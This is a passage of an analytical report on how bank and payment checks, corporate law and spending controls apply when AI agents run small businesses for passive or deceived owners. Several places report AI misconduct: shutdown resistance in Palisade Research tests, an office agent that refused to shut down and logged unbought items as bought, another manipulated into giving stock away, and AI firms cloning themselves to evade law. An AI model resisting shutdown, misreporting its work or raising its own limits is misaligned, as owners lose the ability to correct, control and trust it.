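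The wording of the rule partly supports the critic. After the list of titles, it adds anyone else who "regularly performs similar functions", which suggests that the people with titles are also supposed to perform functions. But the rule lists "managing member" as an example of someone who qualifies, and it sets no further test of how much managing the member does. FinCEN's expectation also concerns access to information, and the passive owner has plenty of that, since the emails about the legal documents and the two freelancers are in his inbox.

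The requirement to name somebody also creates a difficulty for the critic. Even when no shareholder reaches 25 percent, the bank must identify one individual under the control prong, so the company can't answer "nobody". If the passive owner's answer is false, no true answer exists, and a lawful translation business can't honestly open a bank account. FinCEN may one day decide that this is the right result, but there is no sign that it has considered the question. It wrote its description of the control person in 2016 and reissued it unchanged in May 2026, in a document that covers trusts, investment funds, embassies and flight schools but not AI agents.

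The premise therefore seems to hold for an owner who could look into the business and step in but doesn't. It is much less certain for one who no longer can. Suppose the agent moves the company's email and records to a new provider and the owner never gets a password. He is still the managing member, but he has lost the access to day-to-day information that FinCEN expects him to have. His certification was true when he gave it. The law doesn't require him to revisit it on any fixed date, and the bank has no reason to ask about it.

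## The view that legal responsibility is what the checks are for

People who think the checks exist to establish legal responsibility want the state to have a person it can question, sue or prosecute. The bank's file on the translation company identifies one. Even if he has lost the password to his company email, he is still the company's owner, and the police can still find him at the address he gave the bank. On this view, the checks don't need to establish who set last month's prices, because that is the owner's concern.

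Like the restaurant owner who lives abroad, most owners leave some decisions to others. A shopkeeper hands her tax return to an accountant, and airlines have let software adjust fares for decades. Banks have never tested whether the shopkeeper understands her tax return. She could lose money if it is wrong, so she has a reason to choose a good accountant and ask questions.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls connecting an AI agent's actions to a human who may have to answer for them "thin" identification, and compares it to KYC rules. On this view, an investigator who looks behind a passive owner and finds nobody else hasn't failed, because the owner can hand over the company's records and switch the agent off, and will have to explain what happened.

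### Directors who paid no attention

Courts have long dealt with people who held an office but did none of its work. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981). Pritchard & Baird was a family reinsurance brokerage that passed money between insurance companies and the reinsurers that took on part of their risk. Lillian Pritchard was a director and, after her husband died in 1973, the largest shareholder, with 48 percent. Her husband had warned her that their son Charles would "take the shirt off my back", but she visited the offices only once and never read the annual accounts.

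Charles and his brother William were taking their clients' money, which the accounts listed as "shareholders' loans". The loans rose from about $510,000 in January 1970 to $10.3 million five years later, and the firm went bankrupt at the end of 1975. The trial court entered judgment for $10,355,736.91 plus interest against Mrs. Pritchard's estate. It rejected the argument that she was old, grieving and dominated by her sons.

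The state's highest court agreed that she was liable. It held that directors must understand the basics of the company's trade, stay informed and regularly review its accounts, though they don't have to inspect daily business. The firm's accounts ran to three or four pages, and even a quick reading would have exposed the theft.

This should worry a passive owner who looks only at the bank balance, but inattention alone was not enough for liability. The plaintiffs also had to show that an attentive director would have prevented the loss, and the trial judge thought the sons would have given way to any moderately firm objection. The court contrasted this with *Barnes v. Andrews*, a 1924 case in which Judge Learned Hand held a figurehead director not liable. That company had failed through general mismanagement, and nobody could tell how much money a single attentive director would have saved.

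Pritchard & Baird also held its clients' money in trust, so Mrs. Pritchard owed duties to the clients as well as to the shareholders, which is unusual for a director. The translation company doesn't normally hold other people's money. If its agent ruined it with badly priced contracts, a claim against an inattentive director would look more like *Barnes*. The claim would look more like *Francis* if the agent kept client deposits that it should have returned and the accounts showed this every month.

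In *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, Kesten and Kraakman (2025) describe the underlying rule as a minimum, objective duty of attentiveness and as the traditional majority view in American law. In their subtitle, they criticize the decision as a good story that makes bad law.

Britain has put similar duties into statute. Part 10 of the *Companies Act 2006*, headed *A company's directors*, requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person doing the same job. This is a minimum, and directors with special expertise must meet a higher standard. Directors must also exercise independent judgment. According to ICAEW's *General duties owed to the company*, they can take advice but must decide for themselves whether to follow it. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Directors’ duties* adds that they may delegate their powers where the company's articles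 allow.

Company Law Club's *Directors' duties* explains that directors don't breach the duty of independent judgment by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. A passive owner could perhaps use this exception by writing the agent into the constitution. The duty of care has no such exception, so he would still have to supervise the agent.

British judges have held directors responsible for failing to supervise. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three of Leeson's superiors from acting as company directors. It held that directors may delegate work and trust their staff to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise the work they delegate. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), two sisters sat on the board of a lending company while their brother,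 who ran it, stole from it. They knew that he had convictions for dishonesty and did nothing. The trial judge found that they had breached their duties but that most of the losses would have happened anyway. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the losses and held the sisters liable.

If the translation company were British and its passive owner were the director, he would almost certainly be in breach of his duties as a director. But he owes those duties to the company, and while it is solvent, he is the only person who could make it sue him. If it becomes insolvent, a liquidator can bring the claim, and the government can seek to disqualify him as a director for up to 15 years, which would affect him even if he had no money to pay the claim.

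A deceived owner's hidden partner may owe the same duties. The Chartered Governance Institute notes that directors' duties apply equally to a "shadow director", someone whose instructions the official directors usually follow. This would cover a human fraudster behind the supposed woman in Lisbon but, like the nominee rules, not an AI agent acting alone.

### When the agent makes the contract

A customer who has a contract with the translation company doesn't need to prove that anybody supervised the agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without human review. Under the act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 gives these contracts similar protection, as long as the program's action is legally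 attributable to the person it would bind.

The model law's drafters explained that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because a tool has no will of its own. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and not just automatically, and left the courts to adapt. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law likewise treats a program as its user's instrument, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that only a person can be an "agent" in the legal sense, so an AI agent isn't one.

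Treating the AI as a tool rather than an employee probably makes things worse for the company. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but it is harder to argue that about one's own tool.

Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was much simpler than an agent that runs a company, but a business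 with such an agent would still struggle to do better with the same argument.

Legal responsibility doesn't change much when the owner is deceived. He never knowingly deployed an AI agent, but his company let his "partner" deal with customers in its name and kept the money, so a court would probably hold the company to the contracts.

### What the owner himself can lose

So far only the company owes anything, and an LLC exists largely to protect its owner from liability for its debts. *Francis* also concerned the director of a corporation. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note, but an LLC needs no directors.

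The members of an LLC have no general duty to manage it. Under the uniform LLC act, which many states have adopted in some form, members who run the company must avoid gross negligence, recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. Members who leave management to a separate manager owe no duty of care merely as members. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, eliminate fiduciary duties, although a basic obligation of good faith remains.

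Even where a duty exists, the sole owner of the translation company owes it mainly to his own company. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), Delaware's Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent LLC can't sue its managers on the company's behalf. A bankruptcy trustee might sue, but may not think it worthwhile for a small firm with no money.

Creditors can also ask a court to "pierce the veil" and make the owner pay personally. Arbel and colleagues list the usual grounds as too little capital, mixing the company's money with the owner's, and using the company as cover for fraud. They don't list neglect, and under the uniform act, failing to observe management formalities is no ground for making a member liable, so showing that the owner never held a meeting doesn't help a creditor.

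Courts can be strict about the other grounds too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The defendant had split his taxi business into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that thin capital and insurance weren't enough to make him personally liable, and that the pedestrian would have to show he was running the business as his own.

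A more promising claim is that the owner was negligent himself. Limited liability doesn't protect people from claims over their own wrongful acts. If a client had complained that the agent was sending confidential contracts to the wrong people, and the owner had left it running, the client could argue that the owner personally caused the next leak. This argument could work against a passive owner who had received a warning. It is weaker against one who received no warning, and weaker still against a deceived owner who didn't know there was an agent to supervise.

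A victim who sues and wins may still have nothing to collect, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Suppose that a leak would cost a client $500,000, that its yearly probability is 4 percent if nobody checks the agent and 1 percent if the owner does, and that checking takes $5,000 worth of his time. Checking is worthwhile overall because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But if the company has $40,000 and the owner can lose nothing else, checking reduces his own expected loss by only $1,200. Even if every victim sued and won, he would need about $167,000 at stake for checking to be worth his time.

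Criminal liability doesn't depend on the owner's wealth, but it usually depends on what he knew. The main US money laundering offence applies only if the defendant knew that the money came from some kind of crime. Prosecutors can prove wilful blindness instead, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A man who sincerely trusts his partner in Lisbon has done neither, and an owner who ignores his email out of laziness probably hasn't either. In Britain, suspicion is enough for the main laundering offences, so a deceived owner who had doubts and carried on would be more likely to be convicted there.

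Some rules apply even to people who don't know they are breaking them. The US Treasury, for example, can impose civil penalties for unknowing sanctions violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had left sanitation to his subordinates. He was fined $250. Prosecutors use the doctrine behind that conviction mainly for food, drugs and similar dangers to public health, and nobody has extended it to owners of businesses in general.

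The responsibility view is largely right that the checks give the state someone to find, but it is much weaker on what the state can then do to him. It is strongest when the company is solvent, the director could have seen the problem in the accounts, or the owner ignored a warning. A deceived owner with no savings may face little more than a police interview. That interview could still be useful, since he may have months of messages from the "partner" on his phone.

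### Deterrence when software makes the decision

Legal responsibility is also supposed to prevent harm by making people think before they act. When an AI agent runs the business, the person who would be held liable isn't making the decisions.

Arbel and colleagues think holding owners liable can solve only a small share of the problem. They imagine a legal system in which a Wal-Mart employee kills people and only Wal-Mart is liable. Wal-Mart could screen and supervise its staff better, but it can't read their minds or watch them every minute, while the employee could have chosen not to kill anyone. An AI agent's owner is in a similar position, and checking every decision would remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

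They would therefore let the law act on the agents as well. They propose an "A-corp", a company that is run by AI agents, owned by humans, and required to publicly disclose its owners. Every action would carry a digital certificate linking it to the company. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so it would be set back if a court took the company's assets. A competent agent would obey the law to avoid this, even if it were not conscious and felt no fear.

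Andres Knobel doubts that anything like the A-corp proposal would work. He writes in ACAMS Today that neither the chance of being caught nor the severity of the penalty deters an AI agent. His view conflicts with the proposal less than it seems to, because he is thinking mainly of prison, which can't deter software, whereas the proposal relies on taking resources from an agent that plans ahead.

Copying is a bigger difficulty for the proposal. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a warning from two researchers that AI-run companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. A fine matters less to an agent if a copy can pursue the same goal through another company. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each new company costs money. But they also cite evidence that copies matter. In 2025 experiments by Palisade Research,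 which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when the prompt stated that the machine held the only copy of them. If a threat works best against an agent with no copies, courts can't rely on it, because software is easy to copy.

Arbel and colleagues would let A-corp owners keep limited liability. They argue that punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented the harm is pointless, and that existing doctrines already reach many owners who could have. The second claim looks optimistic for passive owners. A passive owner could often have prevented the harm by reading his email, yet neglect alone rarely makes an LLC's owner personally liable.

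### Companies with no humans at all

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law already allows a company to have no human in it. His *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) describes a founder who sets up an LLC, adopts an operating agreement under which software controls its actions, transfers the software to it and then leaves. The LLC then has no members but can still own property and make contracts, so the software can do these things through it.

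Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that courts wouldn't allow this. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that the same statute provides for periods when a company has no members, and that Virginia expressly recognises LLCs that start without any. The uniform act dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern treats such time limits as defaults that a founder can change. Bayern seems to have the better argument about the wording, but Scherer may still be right about how judges would rule, because they dislike feeling tricked.

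LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's technique works and finds this alarming. Software could trade and accumulate wealth behind a company's identity, and LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime, because software is harder to catch than a human and "impossible to punish". States compete to attract companies, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. US governments also can't tell who controls the companies they register, so they wouldn't know which ones to ban.

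Arbel and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI-run companies with known owners would make agents easier to govern. They also cite Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, who argued in 2025 that existing technical and commercial systems constrain harmful agents and that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy agents.

In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill to create a category of AI-operated companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Human shareholders would be optional. Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The bill would therefore allow a company to have no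 human owner while still requiring people who can be sued.

Delaware's draft bill would keep the owner but limit the owner's liability. It would let AI agents serve as the legally recognised managers of an "artificial intelligence company" in a supervised trial. Nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by mid-November, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Its main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that it is meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, describes one human or corporate member behind each company, whose protection is conditional. An agent's contract would bind the company only if the company's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. This could leave customers worse off than under the ordinary rule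 that a business is responsible for what its tools do.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal identity gives responsibility and damages "a defined target". Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm building the system, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the state official who would run the trial. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls this combination "the catch". TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor on 26 October for documents about the plan. A defined target is useful, but how much a victim recovers depends on what the company owns.

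The translation company already has a human owner, so it needs none of these devices. Bayern thinks a company is a poor way to free software from human control if its single founder stays on, because by default the founder can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits. These powers are a reason to worry less about a passive owner.

The default can be changed, however. Bayern points out that an operating agreement can be written to be extremely difficult to amend, even in a single-member company, or to require an outsider's consent for any amendment. In one of Bayern's examples, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered across the world and needs 990 of them to agree to any change, which leaves real members without any power. A deceived owner could sign away his power without understanding the document, particularly if the partner he trusts drafted it. LLCs generally don't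 have to file their operating agreements with the state, so the registry would still show a company with a human owner.

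## The view that limits on delegated authority keep the owner in charge

Payment firms argue that a passive owner can leave decisions to an AI agent and remain in charge, provided he decides in advance what the agent may do. He then doesn't have to watch the agent constantly or rely on a lawsuit afterwards. Employers have long delegated this way. A restaurant manager with a company card, for example, can buy vegetables but not a van, and the owner doesn't need to check every grocery receipt.

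PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) applies the idea to software and calls it a mistake to assume that agents will need their own money. According to PYMNTS's *Why the Fed Thinks B2B Payments Are Already Built for Agentic* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller argues that business purchases may suit the arrangement especially well because explicit rules tend to govern them.

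Stripe is the obvious firm to examine because it checks the people behind businesses and sells tools that let AI agents handle a business's money. It has become a leader in payments by AI shopping assistants, according to Yang in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*.

### What Stripe checks about the owner

Stripe must ask most private US companies the same questions about ownership and control as a bank does, as Stripe's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements* explains. The translation company names the same man in answer to both.

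Some checks depend on how much money the account has processed. Under Stripe's *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies*, the business's representative gives the last four digits of a tax number at the start, and all listed owners must do so once the account has processed $500,000. If every invoice were for $2,400, the translation company would reach that threshold with its 209th payment. The extra requirement would add nothing, because the company's only owner is also its representative.

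A duty to report changes is more relevant to a passive owner. Stripe's *"Know Your Customer" obligations* requires account holders to promptly report any change in their owners, their representative or the nature of their business. The agent's move from product manuals to legal documents is arguably a change in the nature of the business. But the owner would have to report it, and he doesn't know it happened.

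Stripe does ask about AI agents, but at a different point, when the owner creates a key that gives software access to the account.

### How an agent sends an invoice

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer lets it act by giving it a list of functions, each with a description and its required inputs. The model picks a function and fills in the inputs, and ordinary software then carries out the call. In an example from eesel AI's *A complete overview of the Stripe Agent Toolkit in 2026*, the model chooses a function that creates a payment link, then supplies the product's name and price.

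Stripe released its agent toolkit, a package of such functions, in November 2024. According to The Letter Two's *Stripe Releases SDK Enabling Payment and Billing Capabilities for AI Agents* (2024), the toolkit worked with several popular systems for building agents, and Stripe called it "an early exploration" and advised developers to use test mode. *Agents Open the Wallet* reports that even the first version could issue single-use virtual debit cards and show a user a purchase for approval before the agent made it.

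The agent's powers depend on its key, a long string of characters that software presents with each request. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system with a company's full secret key can do anything in the company's account. A restricted key carries only the permissions that the owner selects, and Stripe returns an error if the agent tries anything else. This is much better than instructing the agent not to issue refunds, because the agent might misread or ignore an instruction but can't add permissions to its key.

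Stripe now also runs a server through which agents can use much of its system. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an agent with the right permissions can create products, set prices, offer coupons, start subscriptions and produce payment links. It can also create an invoice, add items to it and finalise it. It can prepare an application to form a company, but a human must sign and submit it.

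An owner can connect an agent to this server by signing in and granting it access, or by creating an agent key. If he signs in, the session ends after 14 days and he must authorise the agent again. Stripe recommends the key for software that needs "independent, persistent access". An owner who wants to stay passive has an obvious reason to choose the key, because the 14-day sessions would bring him back to his account about twice a month, if only to renew the agent's access.

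According to Stripe's *API keys*, the owner creates an agent key by selecting "Authorizing agent access to your account" as the key's purpose. Stripe planned for the server to start rejecting full secret keys, and restricted keys without the agent tag, in December 2026. This would close off the most careless way of connecting an agent through the server.

### Which actions wait for a human

Permissions settle what an agent can ever do. For some permitted actions, Stripe also makes the agent wait.

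If the owner has connected the agent by signing in, Stripe marks refunds, currency conversions and money transfers as needing "human confirmation". The owner opens a link, reviews the request and has 24 hours to approve it. The documentation does not mark creating a product or payment link, or finalising an invoice, as needing this confirmation.

Agent keys work under approval rules instead. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a reviewer must by default approve refunds, cancelled subscriptions, currency conversions, payouts and other outgoing payments. The owner can change or delete these defaults and write his own rules based on the amount, who or what is acting, or how many requests arrive in a given period. For example, he could let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 by itself, require his approval for larger ones, and block it from adding a bank account.

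Two-party approval normally needs two people, since nobody may approve their own request. In a one-person company, Stripe treats the agent's key as an actor independent of the owner, so the owner can act as the second party. This design is sensible, but it leaves the owner as the only person who can approve the agent's requests.

The owner can require approval when the agent creates a subscription, a refund or a direct attempt to collect a payment, but not when it creates an invoice. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* states the general principle that by default a human must review and approve any agent action that results in "live money movement", and an invoice doesn't move money until a client pays it.

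### Cards for agents

The 2026 additions mostly concern spending. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a business can give each agent its own virtual card, and the owner can limit the card to certain kinds of seller and cap each purchase or the total over a period. Cards can also be single-use. Meow, another financial firm, sells something similar. Its *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) describes cards that agents issue themselves, with controls on each agent.

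Every attempted purchase with a Stripe card also triggers a request to the business's own software, which can approve or decline it. The request includes the seller, the amount and any notes attached to the card, such as an order number. If the software doesn't respond within the default two seconds, Stripe applies the card's standing rules. That is too little time for a person to review a purchase, so "authorization in real time" usually means that one piece of software checks another.

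Stripe also sets its own limits. Under the standard programme in Stripe's *Issuing for your business*, a company can spend up to $500 per card per day and $5,000 per week, and can create up to 25 cards per week. Each card belongs to a cardholder, whom Stripe defines as an individual authorised to use it, so a card is still meant to be in a person's name even if an AI agent does all the shopping.

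### A wallet that asks every time

Link, Stripe's consumer wallet, began with a stricter approach. When Stripe launched Link's wallet for agents in April 2026, the user had to review each spending request, according to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. After the user approves, the agent receives a one-time card or a payment token, and it never sees the user's real card number.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes how a user approves an agent's spending request. The agent submits an amount and a reason of at least 100 characters, which the user reads when deciding. To get a one-time card, the agent must also name the seller. The user has 30 minutes to respond. If the price rises after approval, the agent must ask again. The user must approve with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint rather than a password, because Link wants to ensure that "only a human in the loop" can approve.

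Hill, who runs the product, wrote at the launch that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. Stripe may have since added these controls. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* now gives users the choice of approving each purchase or approving "a budget". But according to Link's help page, users must still approve every purchase biometrically, and the technical guide describes only requests for single purchases. Consumers also approve the total every time in the arrangement Stripe announced for Meta's assistant Muse to use Link. Budgets may be available only with some agents, or the help page may be out of date.

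Business accounts don't have this ambiguity. A company card with a monthly cap already lets an agent buy things without asking anyone, and an owner can write approval rules for refunds and payouts. Constellation Research's *How Stripe sees agentic commerce developing* (2026) reports that Stripe is preparing for agents that transact without humans in the loop. According to Konrad (2026), in *Data*, Link powered about 200 agents by October, up from about 70 in September, although they remained a small part of a service with 300 million users.

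### Signed permission

Stripe's records mostly stay with Stripe and its customer. A seller or bank that receives a payment from an AI agent may want its own proof that someone authorized the payment.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to provide that proof. Its basic record is a "mandate", a cryptographically signed statement that lets anyone detect later changes. If the customer is present, the agent fills a cart, the seller signs it to guarantee the contents and price, and the customer signs the same cart to agree to them.

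If the customer won't be present for the purchase, they sign an "intent mandate" beforehand. The mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date, and includes the agent's restatement of what the customer asked for. The agent can buy once it finds something that meets the conditions. A seller who doubts whether an item fits can require the customer to confirm.

A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the issuing bank that an AI agent took part and whether a human was present. The bank can consider this when judging the risk of fraud. None of the identity checks on the translation company records how a purchase happened.

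However, "human not present" means only that nobody confirmed the final cart. The customer may have written very careful conditions an hour earlier. And if an owner approves every cart without reading it, those purchases all count as "human present."

Visa and Mastercard replace the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Mastercard registers agents before they can pay. Visa has cardholders confirm their instructions to an agent and compares later payment requests with those instructions. FluxA, a company that sells agent payments, says both programmes have moved from pilots to live transactions. It describes credentials with spending limits, seller restrictions, expiry dates and a record that links each charge to an agent and an authorisation. Agents can also pay with Visa or Mastercard tokens created from cards that Stripe issues.

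### One invoice and one purchase

Suppose the translation company's owner gives his agent a key with permission to manage customers, invoices and refunds. He also gives it a single-use card with a $200 cap. The agent translates a contract for a law firm, sends an invoice for $2,400, and buys $180 worth of legal dictionaries. The law firm then complains about a late delivery, and the agent decides to refund $300.

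The table follows these steps under Stripe's default rules, and adds two other ways in which the agent could have bought the dictionaries.

| Step | Credential | Who set the limit | Does a human approve it? | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the $2,400 invoice | Agent key | The owner chose the key's permissions. Nobody capped the amount. | No | The invoice, and the key's request log |
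| Law firm pays | The law firm's card or bank account | The law firm and its bank | Probably, at the law firm | The payment and the new balance |
| Agent buys $180 of supplies with the company card | Single-use virtual card | The owner ($200), and Stripe ($500 per card per day) | No | Seller, amount, authorisation and final charge |
| Alternative: the purchase goes through Link | One-time card or token, issued after approval | The owner approves $180, within Link's own limits | Yes, with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint | The request, the agent's stated reason and the payment |
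| Alternative: the purchase goes through Google's protocol, with the owner absent | Signed mandates and a payment credential | The owner, in the conditions he signed | Only when he signs the conditions | The conditions, the cart, and that no human was present |
| Agent tries to refund $300 | Agent key | Stripe's default rule, which the owner can change | Yes, the owner | The request, and his answer if he gives one |

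Link is a consumer wallet, so in that version the owner would probably pay with his own card and reclaim the money from the company.

Under these defaults, the $2,400 invoice goes out without a human seeing it, while a $300 refund has to wait for one. This makes sense for a payment firm, because a refund takes money out of the account, whereas the law firm can refuse to pay a wrong invoice. But for the owner, the invoice may be the more serious decision. The dictionaries can cost the company about $180. By selling a translated contract, the agent has committed the company to getting every clause right, and the claim over a bad mistake could be many times the price.

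Stripe's approval requests expire after 14 days. If the owner never opens the request for the refund, he loses nothing immediately, but the law firm doesn't get its $300, and the agent can't fix the problem without him.

### A cap compared with a password

The strongest claim for this view is that an owner who sets caps and can read a full log has more control than one who hands over a password.

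Say the translation company keeps $40,000 where the agent can reach it, and the owner checks the balance every four weeks. If the agent has unrestricted access, it could lose all $40,000 between two checks. With one reusable company card and only Stripe's standard limit of $500 a day, it could spend $14,000. Stripe lets some businesses allow their agents to create more cards. In that case, the weekly limit would stop the agent at $20,000. If the owner sets his own cap of $1,000 a month and keeps the power to change it, the agent could spend about $1,000.

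The owner's own cap matters most in this example. Stripe's limits halve the possible loss but still leave a lot of money at risk for an owner who checks once a month. The agent also must not be able to change the cap. Stripe's guide suggests that when spending nears a limit, a business's software can notify the cardholder "or adjust the limit". If the agent can raise its own cap, the owner no longer decides how much it can spend.

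The log is another advantage. An owner who gives an agent its own key can see which requests the agent made and when, whereas an owner who leaves a restaurant to a human manager depends largely on what the manager remembers and chooses to tell him. The log could also help a client who sues a passive owner for negligence, since an unanswered approval request could show that the owner had a warning.

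Limits on delegated authority do keep the owner in charge, and owners of small businesses often have less control than this over their human staff. But this depends on the owner choosing the limits with some care and sometimes looking at the results.

### Permission without understanding

The records prove that somebody gave permission. They don't prove that he understood what he was permitting or ever read the log.

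The Link wallet comes closest to requiring attention, because a human must be present for each purchase. But Link tells users that they approve only the proposed amount and are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. The agent also supplies the explanation on the approval screen, so an owner misled about his business could see the correct price beside a false reason for the purchase and approve it using a face scan.

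An owner's permission can also stay in force after his understanding of the business is out of date. The passive owner may have known exactly what he wanted in January, when he set a monthly spending cap for a company that translated product manuals. When the agent moves into translating legal documents, the same cap applies, every purchase stays within it, and the records look orderly. A spending cap also does very little to control which clients the agent accepts, what it charges them or what it promises them.

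Someone also has to read the log of what the agent did. Stripe's *Agentic commerce* advises businesses with purchasing agents to build in human review at defined thresholds and to keep audit trails. But Stripe's guide to cards for agents also suggests having agents scan transactions for unusual activity, match charges to orders and dispute overcharges "without manual oversight". A second agent might do this well, and would probably catch more errors than an inattentive person. But if nobody reads its reports, no person is checking the purchases, even if the audit trail is complete. The approval events that Stripe lists for its security history include rule changes and answers to requests, but not whether the owner has looked at what the agent did.

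The deceived owner exposes a different weakness, because the special rules for agents work only if somebody identifies the agent. He thinks his partner is a woman in Lisbon, so he has no reason to create an agent key for her and would more naturally invite her to join the account as a colleague. Stripe's default rules for agent keys would then not apply to her actions, and the account's history would attribute them to a team member.

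## Whether an AI agent can run a business whose owner does not decide

All three views assume that an AI agent could run the translation company while its owner did something else. If no agent could, the gap in the checks would matter very little, because the business would soon fail or its owner would have to start making decisions again.

The most detailed evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. A service called Polsia sells something similar to the public, though most of what is known about it comes from its founder. In May 2026, ClawBank announced that its agent had set up a company by itself.

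An agent counts as running a business if it makes the decisions and the business keeps trading, even at a loss. The bank's file on the translation company would look the same if the agent were steadily losing the owner's savings, as long as it kept taking orders and paying bills.

### From a simulation to a vending machine

Andon Labs started with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business for a year, over tens of thousands of steps. When the company built it in late 2024, models struggled to carry out several actions in a row, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account. Claude Sonnet 3.5 concluded that somebody had hacked its bank account, and it tried to contact the FBI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline. The simulation has no maximum score,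 and newer models have kept breaking the record, with no sign of scores levelling off.

A simulated vending machine has no real customers, so in mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. IntuitionLabs describes this trial, called Project Vend. The first agent gave goods away, turned down good offers and began to write as if it had a body. Later models did better, and by the end of 2025 the best ones could run the machine at a profit, technews reports.

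A similar machine did much worse in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* in late 2025. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the machine's agent started with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 each. Within days, reporters had talked it into cutting every price to zero. They also persuaded it to buy a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, all of which it gave away. It ended more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic concluded that its agents needed substantial human support even with better tools.

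A PlayStation costs several times the $80 spending cap, so either somebody had raised the cap or it didn't work. Even a working cap would not have stopped the agent from giving away everything it had already bought. The reporters were trying to break the machine. Most customers of a small business don't do that, but a business open to the public will eventually have one who does.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought humans couldn't do much better than an AI at running a vending machine. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a new trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that asked it to treat a request as officially approved. But it couldn't cope with dozens of requests at once. It lost track of orders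 and recorded some items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. An owner who relied on Vendo's records would have believed for days that those items had been bought.

One of the journalists told Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. An agent that obeyed such an order from anybody would be very easy to sabotage, so the refusal isn't necessarily alarming. But it means an owner can't count on stopping an agent by asking, and needs control of the account it spends from or the computer it runs on.

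### Andon Market

Andon Labs' largest American trial is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened on 10 April 2026. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Petersson and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an AI agent called Luna. They told it to make a profit. Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and uses a faster, cheaper Google model for phone calls.

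Luna chose the kind of shop to open, the stock and the prices. It advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed applicants by video with its camera off. When one asked why, it replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face." It hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs formally employs both, with guaranteed wages, so neither depends on Luna for their pay.

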